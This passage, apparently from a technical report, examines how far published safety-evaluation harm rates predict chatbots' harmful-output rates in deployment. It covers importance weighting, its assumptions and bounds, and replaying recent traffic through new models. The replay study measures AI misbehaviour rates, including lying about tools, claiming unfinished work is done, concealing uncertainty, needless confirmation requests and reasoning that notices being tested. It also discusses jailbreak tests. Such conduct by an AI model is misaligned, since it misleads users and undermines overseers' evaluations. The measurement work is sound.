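| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% / 35.2 | 4.1% / 19.7 | 2.1% / 24.9 | 2.9% / 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% / 2.4 | 8.7% / 9.4 | 0.9% / 7.2 | 3.4% / 12.3 |

Two models can have nearly the same production rate and very different test scores. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 produced hateful replies about equally often in production (38.0 and 39.0 per 100,000), but GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the test prompts and GPT-5.4 on 5.7%. Models with equal test scores can also differ in production. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed on 0.9% of the prompts about sexual content involving minors, but GPT-5.2's production rate was three times GPT-5's.

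For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's failure rate was 0.0% on the test and 11.4 per 100,000 turns in production. That comes to about 80 harmful replies in the team's sample of roughly 700,000 turns, and someone with only the test result would have had no reason to expect any of them.

Changes in test rates between versions can also mislead about production. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rates for violent and non-violent wrongdoing both rose on the test and fell in production. The test recorded failures in eight categories, and all eight test rates rose with GPT-5.1, but only four of the production rates did. With GPT-5.2, all eight test rates fell, while three production rates rose. The test rates would move together like this if a model became generally laxer or stricter with difficult requests. Its production rates also depend on how it handles everyday prompts and on what people ask.

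Over three releases and nine categories, the test rate and the production rate moved in the same direction in 16 of 27 cases. Three of the other 11 cases are for extremism, where the test rate stayed at 0.0% while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000.

Selection on past failure could explain these mismatches, but the figures don't establish that it does. Traffic may have changed between releases, and some of the changes in rates are negligible, such as the fall from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 for self-harm with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's automated graders also changed after GPT-5's original system card, so Williams and colleagues had to use recomputed test rates for that model. A reader who copied the rates from successive cards could mistake a change of grader for a change in the model.

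### Comparing benchmark prompts with real queries

Outsiders rarely have production rates, but they can compare a benchmark's prompts with real ones. Kaur compared two widely cited adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur represented each prompt as a list of numbers in two ways, once from the words it contains and once with a neural network that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

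The benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 on the word-based measure and 0.19 on the neural one. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that using both benchmarks doesn't give a picture of deployment.

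Part of this gap is unsurprising, since harmful requests resemble each other more than they resemble questions about cooking or code. Angell and colleagues also found that even paraphrases of one request can have very different harm probabilities, so an analyst can't convert a distance between texts into an error in the harm rate.

The comparison set also differs somewhat from deployment traffic. Kaur used only first messages and removed duplicates, so a question that thousands of people ask counts once.

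Kaur also points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, which is only part of what a released model receives. Traffic also contains misuse and deliberate attacks, some of them in other languages, in code or in role-play. A benchmark could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing this would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Even a benchmark that matched real attacks perfectly would give the harm rate for attacks only. Forecasting the rate for all traffic would also require the share of traffic that is attacks and the harm rate on everything else.

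### Why developers use adversarial sets

Developers use adversarial sets to stress-test models and compare versions, and a random sample of traffic is poorly suited to both. At GPT-5.4's production rate, 1,000 random turns would contain 0.6 harassing replies on average, while 1,000 Challenging Prompts would yield about 210. If a new version halved both rates, the change would be obvious on the Challenging Prompts, but the random sample would be too small to detect it.

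A test also has to stay difficult to remain useful for comparisons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) says that recent models scored almost perfectly on its older Standard set, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on that set and report results on a harder one instead. If someone continued the old series with scores from the new set, the results would suddenly appear to get worse, even though users had experienced no such change.

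Such tests are also worth keeping because they can catch severe but rare failures. Williams and colleagues want forecasts to be based on realistic prompts, but they still consider traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks. An attacker keeps trying prompts until one works, so the average harmful-output rate over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what an attacker can obtain.

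For a fair comparison, though, the developer can't choose the prompts by looking for failures in only one of the models. Suppose two models each fail half the time on a different 0.01% of traffic and never on the rest, so their overall failure rates are equal. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model fails 50% of the time and the second 0%.

In the fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the harmful requests than Astra did. OpenAI acknowledges that this is expected because the attackers designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This helps to show whether Astra's training generalises to unfamiliar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

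The objection applies less to OpenAI's multi-turn test, because its attackers adjust to each model's answers. Astra improved on earlier models there too. However, the score has a different meaning, because a model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks. Its success rate therefore depends on n as well as on the prompts.

### What counts as one case

Even with a full description of the prompts, a reader may not know what the percentage is a percentage of. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic drew five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful replies.

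If one bad reply was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful replies, and the rate per reply is between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the replies to it, which narrows the range only slightly. Users receive single replies, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per reply, measured on users' prompts instead of these 328.

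Adaptive attacks raise a similar difficulty. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run one attack. Kaur warns that counting the messages as a hundred independent trials would greatly inflate the sample size, and considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such statistics in their own favour.

Missing counts appear to be common. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly outcomes on related prompts depended on each other. The most recent disclosure dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't cover current system cards.

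### What recent system cards disclose

OpenAI has become more careful in describing its prompts. In August 2025, its card for GPT-5 described the Production Benchmarks, the set used for the Challenging Prompts scores, as a more challenging set with "conversations representative of production data". By December 2025, its card for GPT-5.2 described them as representative of "challenging examples from production data" and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A reader who notices only the word "representative" could still mistake the scores for a forecast of harmful-output rates in deployment.

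OpenAI repeats the warning in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, cautioning that the older models' results on jailbreak prompts don't represent their performance on real traffic. It also tells readers not to treat the results for users under 18 as estimates of how often the behaviours occur, because the tests focus on difficult cases. The distinction still matters for newer releases, because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, again has a section on Challenging Prompts.

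Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests and, separately, a low rate of refusals on benign ones. To forecast harm in deployment from these results, an analyst would also need to know what share of requests are harmful and how often the model gives harmful replies to benign requests, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

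### Questions to ask about a published rate

Kaur proposes a template for reporting tests that find no harmful replies. Separately for each model and category of harm, evaluators would report how they tried to elicit harm, the unit of counting, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of replies per prompt, and the distance between the test prompts and each component of traffic. They would also report how often the same procedure succeeds against a reference model known to have the harmful capability. Without this check, a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that the attack was weak.

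The template has no line for selection on past failure, so an evaluator could complete it without revealing that the prompts came from an older model's mistakes. Adding that point gives a set of questions for any published harm rate:

- Who or what produced the prompts, and how did the developer choose among them?
- If the developer chose prompts because models had failed on them, which models were these, and is one of them part of the comparison?
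- Which common kinds of prompt are missing, such as everyday requests, long conversations or messages with attached files?
- Did every model receive the same prompts, or did the prompts depend on its earlier replies?
- Is one case a reply, a prompt with several replies, a conversation or a whole attack, and how many failures were there out of how many cases?
- Does the score average over all the prompts, or only over the attacks that worked best?
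- Did the prompts, the judge or the policy change between this figure and the one beside it?
- Does the developer also give an estimate for ordinary traffic, and which users and dates does it cover?

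## Converting an evaluation rate into a deployment rate by reweighting

An analyst who knows which prompts were used to measure a published rate can try to correct for how they differ from real traffic. The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each test result by the ratio of its prompt's frequency in traffic to its frequency in the test. This requires only the existing results and an estimate of what users send, so the analyst doesn't need to collect new replies from the model.

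### The formula and its assumptions

Let Q(x) and P(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in the evaluation and in traffic. The importance weight is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), written dP/dQ in general notation. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) turns an average over traffic into an average over the evaluation:

H(P) = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) = E_Q[w·h],

where E_Q is the average over prompts drawn from Q. In practice, the analyst draws n prompts from Q, has a judge label each reply yᵢ as 1 (harmful) or 0, and computes (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ. A harmful reply to a prompt that is twice as common in traffic as in the test counts double. As Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, explain, this estimator has the right expected value but may fluctuate widely. For a harm rate, their variance formula becomes

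(E_P[w·h] − H(P)²) / n,

which is large when the model fails on prompts with high weights.

The formula assumes that h is the same function in the test and in use. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, a term from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira found that when a model is fitted to one population and applied to another, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the two densities if the model has the wrong form, but equal weights are best if the form is right. Similarly, an analyst who knew exactly how h depends on the prompt could compute the traffic rate without weighting any test results.

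Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton note in *Failing Loudly* (2019) that correcting for a shift requires an assumption of this kind, and that most researchers assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under label shift, outcomes become more or less common but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption for chatbots, because the prompt produces the reply.

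The second assumption, overlap, is that every kind of prompt in traffic has some chance of appearing in the evaluation. The weight is undefined where Q(x) is zero, so the weighted average leaves those prompts out. With exact weights, the average then equals H(P) minus the harm from the missing prompts, so it can only underestimate H(P). Angell and colleagues need the same condition when they sample replies to a single prompt from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight them. They can guarantee it by mixing some of the original model into the unsafe one.

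### The covariance of weights and harm

If overlap holds, the weights average 1 over the evaluation, because Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) is just the sum of P(x). Subtracting the evaluation rate from the traffic rate then shows why the gap between them is a covariance:

H(P) − H(Q) = E_Q[w·h] − E_Q[w] · E_Q[h] = Cov_Q(w, h).

The covariance is usually negative for tests built from difficult prompts. It is positive when the failures occur on prompts that the test under-represents, in which case the test understates the traffic rate. For example, a test full of crude requests for weapons could have a positive covariance if the model refuses them all but gives bad advice about medication.

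The sign of the covariance between w and h depends on the model as well as the prompts. Two models tested on the same prompts and deployed on the same traffic have the same weights, but the covariance can be negative for one and positive for the other. The gap between the two rates can't exceed the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of h, so if every weight is close to 1, the rates are close whichever prompts the model fails on.

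### Estimating the rate stratum by stratum

Nobody can measure P(x) for individual prompts, since most long conversations occur only once. Analysts therefore group prompts into strata and proceed as follows:

1. Define strata within which h varies little, using features that are available for both test prompts and traffic.
2. Sort a random sample of traffic into the strata to estimate each one's share, pᵢ.
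3. Run the model on nᵢ test prompts from each stratum, and compute the share of harmful replies, ĥᵢ.
4. Add up the products to get the estimate, Σ pᵢ ĥᵢ.
5. Compute its variance, Σ pᵢ² hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/nᵢ, assuming known shares and independent prompts with one reply each.

The evaluation shares don't appear in step 4 because each ĥᵢ is already an average within its stratum. Weighting every reply by pᵢ/qᵢ gives the same result if qᵢ is the stratum's actual share of the test.

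Errors in the traffic shares matter most for rare, dangerous strata. In the example with models A and B, jailbreak-like prompts make up 0.01% of traffic and contribute 3 harmful replies per 100,000 prompts for model A. If the traffic classifier mistakenly puts 0.1% of ordinary prompts in this stratum, the stratum's estimated share rises to 0.11% and its estimated contribution rises to 33 per 100,000.

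Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, build the same idea into an evaluation method. They estimate how often a model answers correctly at each value of a profile, such as difficulty or subject, then weight the profiles by their shares in deployment. They use careful labels for only some items because these are expensive, and reduce the noise with cheap scores from automated judges on every item. Their experiments test the estimates for each profile, but they treat deployment weighting only in theory. They assume covariate shift in the profile rather than the full prompt, so the assumption fails if users' hard questions differ from the benchmark's in ways that affect the answers.

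### Reweighting models A and B

The evaluation in the example contains sensitive, openly harmful and jailbreak-like prompts, but no ordinary ones. The weights of the three tested strata are 0.05, 0.0018 and 0.00033. Even if the test measured h perfectly in all three, reweighting would give the wrong answer for B:

| Harmful replies per 100,000 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual traffic rate | 6.8 | 12.8 |
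| Reweighted estimate | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Reweighted estimate divided by the average weight | 527 | 264 |

The estimate for A is only 15% too low, but the estimate for B is 77% too low, because 77% of B's harmful outputs come from ordinary prompts. Reweighting reduces both rates to a plausible size but still ranks the models in the wrong order.

The average weight should reveal the problem. It would be 1 under overlap, but here it is 0.011 because the tested strata make up only 1.1% of traffic. Many analysts, however, divide the weighted sum of harmful replies by the sum of the weights. This self-normalised estimator is useful when the weights are known only up to a constant, and Zhang and colleagues use it for their deployment-weighted scores. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for code, uses it to estimate failure rates because it is more stable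 when some test cases are much more likely to be selected than others. But it in effect divides the weights by 0.011, which makes them average 1 and hides the gap in coverage. The resulting figure for A, 527 per 100,000, is the harm rate within the tested 1.1% of traffic rather than all traffic.

Sets of past failures have the same gap. The weight of a prompt x in such a set is w(x) = H_old(P)/h_old(x), which grows without limit as the old model's harm probability h_old(x) approaches zero. The weight is undefined for prompts where that probability is zero, so reweighting can't recover new failures on those prompts.

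### Reweighting by category with WildChat

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) applies this kind of weighting to published results. For each category of request in AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, it multiplies the share that a model didn't refuse by the category's prevalence in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence or extremism. But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and violence or extremism 0.79%, so the weighted rates are 1.15% and 0.12%.

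The calibration preserves the ranking of models within a category, since it multiplies each model's failure rate by the same number. Adding the categories together can reverse a ranking, although Yu and colleagues say that the calibration preserves it. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 Instruct (8B) in three of the four categories, and its unweighted average refusal rate was higher (85% against 83%). But it refused less often on sexual content (68.8% against 80.2%), which makes up most of the weighted total. The four weighted failure rates therefore add up to 2.0% for Opus and 1.4% for Llama.

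Neither total is a harm rate for all of WildChat, because the calculation omits conversations outside the four categories, the same gap as in the example. It also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, and treats users' requests in a category as if they resembled the benchmark's. A user's request for a love scene and a test prompt asking for something much worse could both count as sexual content. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, and intend the figures to show how much prevalence matters rather than to estimate risk precisely.

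They also had trouble finding traffic shares for narrower strata. To roughly estimate copyright liability, they needed the share of traffic that consists of jailbreak attempts aimed at copyrighted material. They had no reliable figure, so they used the share of all conversations with prominent jailbreak patterns, about 1%. As they note, this probably overstates the risk by including unrelated jailbreaks, but it may also understate it by leaving out people who simply ask for a paywalled article.

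### Adding ordinary prompts to the test

The natural way to fix the test for models A and B is to include ordinary prompts. Suppose a new test has 10,000 prompts, of which 5,000 are ordinary, 1,000 sensitive, 2,500 openly harmful and 1,500 jailbreak-like. Overlap now holds, and the largest weight, which applies to ordinary prompts, is 0.989/0.5, or about 1.98.

The test is still too small to measure a rare harm in a huge stratum. Model A has a 95% chance of giving no harmful replies to the 5,000 ordinary prompts. With that result, the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm probability for ordinary prompts would be about 60 per 100,000. Because the stratum makes up 98.9% of traffic, it could then contribute up to 59 per 100,000 to the traffic rate, while its true contribution is about 1. Model B has a 61% chance of giving no harmful replies, although its true contribution is about 10. A single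 harmful reply from either model would raise its estimated contribution from 0 to 20 per 100,000.

The variance formula gives a standard error of 4.5 per 100,000 for A and 14.0 for B, so we can't reliably tell from this test which model is safer. The ordinary stratum accounts for 95% of A's variance and more than 99% of B's, so adding jailbreak prompts would barely improve the precision of either estimate.

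An analyst would have difficulty noticing this from the results, because the formula requires the true hᵢ, and substituting an observed rate of zero makes the ordinary stratum's estimated variance zero too. If the other strata matched their expected rates, the analyst would report 2.9 per 100,000 for B with a standard error of 0.7, when the true rate is 12.8. For this kind of reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on a variance estimated from the same sample. Computing an upper limit for each stratum avoids the mistake.

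The best way to divide test prompts among strata depends on which strata the harm comes from. With 10,000 prompts, the estimate for A is most precise when 87% of them are ordinary, which gives a standard error of 3.6 per 100,000, compared with 8.2 for a random sample of traffic of the same size. For B, even the best division gives 10.2, hardly better than the 11.3 from random traffic, because most of its harm comes from a stratum that makes up nearly all of the traffic. The analyst also doesn't know the best division before measuring h. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty by using predicted error scores to choose cases within strata, while the stratification limits the harm to the estimate if the scores are wrong.

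### Effective sample size

A common summary of how much information weighting costs is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is approximately n / E_Q[w²]. It gives a rough idea of how many random traffic prompts would be as informative as the weighted test. If all weights are equal, it is n, but a few large weights can make it far smaller. For the test with 5,000 ordinary prompts, it is about 5,100. If only 100 of the 10,000 prompts were ordinary, each would have a weight of 98.9 and the effective sample size would be about 102.

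The average E_Q[w²] equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far P is from Q. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews results showing that reweighting is accurate for any bounded function when n is much larger than this average. The guarantee applies to harm rates because h lies between 0 and 1, but it concerns absolute error. An estimate of zero for model A would be off by only 0.00007 but useless as a forecast.

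The effective sample size also doesn't account for which prompts lead to harmful outputs. It depends only on the weights, so it is 5,100 for both models. But with 5,000 ordinary prompts, the test estimates A's rate about as precisely as 33,000 random traffic prompts would, and B's about as precisely as 6,500.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of traffic from the evaluation, which is the average of log w over traffic. The required number of prompts is roughly the exponential of this divergence, provided that log w doesn't vary too much. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains one advantage of their measure over the chi-squared divergence, which rare, very large weights can dominate and which can be infinite even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is finite.

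For rare events, where the relative error matters, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace all traffic in their formula with only the traffic that leads to the event. If the evaluation is a random sample of traffic, the formula then gives a sample size of 1/H(P), or about 14,700 prompts for model A. That sample would contain one harmful reply on average, so the figure is a rough scale, and a comfortable sample would be larger. A skewed evaluation can need fewer prompts, but only if it over-represents the prompts that cause harm in traffic.

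### Estimating the weights with a classifier

An analyst with many unsorted prompts can estimate the weights without defining strata. The analyst trains a classifier to tell traffic prompts from test prompts and converts its output into a weight. If c(x) is the estimated probability that prompt x comes from traffic, then

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of test prompts / number of traffic prompts).

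The last factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. With equal samples, a prompt that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being traffic has a weight of 4. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) gives this formula, but cites numerical evidence that the resulting ratios can be severely biased when the sample sizes differ or the two distributions overlap poorly.

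Small errors in c(x) become large errors in the weight when c(x) is near 1. Raising c(x) from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999. Few test prompts look this much like traffic, so the estimate may depend on a handful of replies with large, uncertain weights.

If the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, the estimated weights are meaningless. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves of the same width centred at m and −m, whose density ratio at x is exp(2mx). When the curves are far apart, finite samples from them may not overlap. A logistic classifier can then always improve its fit by increasing its slope, so the fitted slope grows without bound, although the correct value is 2m.

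*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that the method usually works when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), but is often severely inaccurate when the divergence is much larger. More data may not help much, since in one of the paper's experiments the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

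The classifier's accuracy is still a useful check on overlap. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) proves that strict overlap, which keeps the probability of belonging to either group away from 0 and 1, limits how well any classifier can separate the groups. If no weight exceeds W, a classifier tested on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment prompts has an accuracy of at most 1 − 1/(2W). An accuracy of 99% on new prompts therefore means that some weights are at least 50. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a model recognised at least 98.9% of test transcripts as tests and mistook 5.38% of production transcripts for tests, which implies an average weight of at least 86 on transcripts that don't look like tests.

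Drawing half of the test prompts from traffic keeps the weights small. The new evaluation distribution is then half P and half Q, and the weight becomes 2w/(w + 1), which can't exceed 2. The traffic half still has to be large enough to contain some failures. For a more targeted check, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new population and seeing how the model performs on them. They developed the method for image classifiers. For a chatbot, it would mean judging replies to the prompts that least resemble the test prompts. This could reveal a stratum missing from the test but wouldn't measure its harm rate.

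### Bounds without exact weights

When the weights are too uncertain to use, an analyst can still try to put limits on the traffic rate. One limit comes from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of prompts. With strata, it is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Since h lies between 0 and 1,

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

For the original evaluation of models A and B, the distance is ½ × (0.989 + 0.19 + 0.4991 + 0.2999) = 0.989. A's test rate of 10.0% is therefore compatible with any traffic rate from 0 to 100%. With 5,000 ordinary prompts in the test, the distance falls to 0.489, but the upper limit on A's traffic rate is still 54%. To determine a rate to within 1 per 100,000 this way, the two distributions would have to agree to within 0.00001 on every set of prompts.

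The largest weight also limits the traffic rate. If w(x) ≤ W for every prompt, then H(P) ≤ W · H(Q). The original evaluation has no finite W because it lacks ordinary prompts. With 5,000 ordinary prompts included, W is 1.98 and A's test rate is 5.0%, so its traffic rate is at most 9.9%. This bound is about 1,460 times the true rate because it multiplies the many failures on jailbreak-like prompts by the weight of ordinary ones. The bound is more useful when the test already resembles traffic. For example, a test rate of 5 per 100,000 and a largest weight of 2 would guarantee a traffic rate of at most 10 per 100,000.

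Without a limit on the weights, even a test that finds no harm gives no information about the harmful-output rate in deployment. Kaur's extreme case is a model that does harm only on prompts the test almost never includes. Suppose those prompts make up one in a million test prompts on average and 99.9999% of traffic, and that every reply to them is harmful. A test of 520 prompts would then find no harm 99.95% of the time. Overlap holds, since the test could have included one of these prompts, but their weight is nearly a million.

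Kaur calls for an assumption linking the traffic to the test, and a maximum weight W can serve as one. If no weight exceeds 2, the 0.57% upper limit on the test rate from 520 clean prompts becomes an upper limit of 1.15% on the traffic rate. Once W reaches about 174, the limit is 100%, which is again uninformative.

An analyst could instead make an assumption about h, such as that ordinary prompts are no more dangerous than sensitive ones. This assumption is true of both models in the example. With perfect measurements of the tested strata, it limits A's traffic rate to at most 105 per 100,000 and B's to at most 52. These bounds are much tighter than the others, but they still make B look safer than A.

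### Fitting past test scores to past production rates

A developer with production data from earlier models can avoid estimating weights by fitting a direct relationship between test scores and production rates. Williams and colleagues did this to predict GPT-5.4's rates from its scores on Challenging Prompts. For each category of harm, they fitted the line

log(production rate) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

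to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then read off the value for GPT-5.4's test score. A slope α of 1 would mean a constant conversion factor between test and production. A slope of 0.5 would mean that quadrupling the test failures doubles the production rate.

Each line has two parameters and is fitted to only three data points, so one unusual release can determine its slope. The table gives the approximate slopes recalculated from the published rates, along with the forecasts and the production rates per 100,000 assistant turns.

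| Category | Slope | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual, GPT-5.4 | Actual, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 53.9 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 0.4 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 0.2 | 18.6 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.4 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.6 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Violence | 0.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
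| Self-harm | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Extremism | – | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

Some forecasts are reasonable. The harassment forecast is 25% too low, and those for violence and self-harm are closer. But for sexual content, the fitted line slopes downward because, among the three earlier models, those with more test failures had lower production rates. When the test failure rate rose from 3.9% to 6.7% with GPT-5.4, the fit therefore predicted that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

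The forecast of 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing is 16 times too low, and it comes from a test with no failures. Because zero has no logarithm, Williams and colleagues smoothed the rate by adding half a failure to the count and one to the number of prompts. The forecast therefore depends on the size of the test set, and would have dropped to about 0.4 with twice as many prompts and still no failures. For extremism, none of the three earlier models had failed on the test either, so the fit had no differences in failures to estimate a slope from.

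Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same production rates as GPT-5.2 gives a closer forecast than the fit in five of the nine categories, and the fit is slightly closer in the other four. The no-change forecast is never wrong by more than a factor of 6, while the fit is wrong by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 for extremism. These figures use the corrected fit. Williams and colleagues found an error in their original calculation after seeing the production data, and fixing it made the fit more accurate.

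The method assumes the relationship between test failures and production failures stays the same from one model to the next. A new model that improves on the test prompts but gets worse on everyday ones breaks that relationship, however well the line fits earlier models. More releases would add data points, but older points may no longer be comparable if traffic and graders have changed.

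## Replaying recent conversations through the new model

A developer with recent conversations from the old model can run the new model on them directly, instead of correcting a test for its unusual prompts. The evaluation distribution Q is then past traffic, so the developer needs no importance weights as long as current traffic is similar. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 series models in a paper from June 2026, revised in July.

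Let P_old be the traffic the old model received and P_new the traffic the new model will receive. The developer wants H_new(P_new), the new model's harm rate on its own traffic, but can't measure it before release. A replay estimates H_new(P_old) instead. The simplest alternative is to assume that nothing will change and use H_old(P_old), the rate already measured for the old model. A replay is worth running only if it forecasts H_new(P_new) better than this previous-rate baseline.

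### The procedure

A deployment simulation has six steps:

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the live product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
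4. Add any important new kinds to the list of categories, and fix the judge's instructions for every category.
5. Compute the share of replies that the judge flags in each category, and record it as the forecast.
6. After the release, apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model, repeat the search for new misbehaviour, and compare.

Drawing turns uniformly makes the forecast a rate over all turns, not a share of users affected.

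The judges have to stay fixed because a stricter judge after the release would raise the measured rate without any change in the model. But a fixed judge makes the same mistakes in the forecast and the later measurement, so if it misses half the harmful replies, the two rates can match perfectly while both are half the true rate.

### Data and forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They excluded Enterprise accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, employees' conversations, and all traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These exclusions apply to both the forecasts and the outcomes, so even a perfect match between them is no evidence about the excluded traffic.

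The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. One of these nine counts replies in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting, labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

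The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the revision. The main results use the revised forecasts, which came too late to inform the release.

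The conversations the team replayed through GPT-5.4 were also fairly old. They dated from 11 December to 31 January, while the outcomes dated from 12 to 26 March.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest use of a replay is to predict whether a harm will become more or less common. The team replayed the same kind of traffic through the old and new models and compared the two rates. For hate, the replay rate was 14.3 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 25.1 with GPT-5.4, so the team predicted a rise. The production rate did rise, from 17.8 to 39.0.

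Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the changes in Challenging Prompts scores over three releases and nine categories. In 13 of the 27 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of Challenging Prompts' six errors were for extremism, where its score never changed. Without these, it was right in 7 of 10 cases. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the replay predicted the right direction for 84% of the changes this large.

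In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both close to chance. This matters less, because a developer has little reason to care whether a rate went from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000.

Some of the replay's correct forecasts depend on very few flagged replies. With GPT-5.4, the forecast for extremism rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, that is a rise of about one flagged reply, so the forecast could easily have got the direction right by chance.

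### Predicting the rate

Across 60 release-category pairs, forecast and production rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where errors by the same factor count equally at high and low rates. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×, so a forecast with the median error would put a true rate of 10 per 100,000 at about 6.7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always much more common than others. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in about 245 replies per 100,000, and both gave harmful mental-health replies in fewer than 6. Any forecast that reproduces this ordering will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, and the median error is about 1.5× for both.

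The two methods differ in which categories they get wrong. The table shows nine of the 20, in replies per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
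| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
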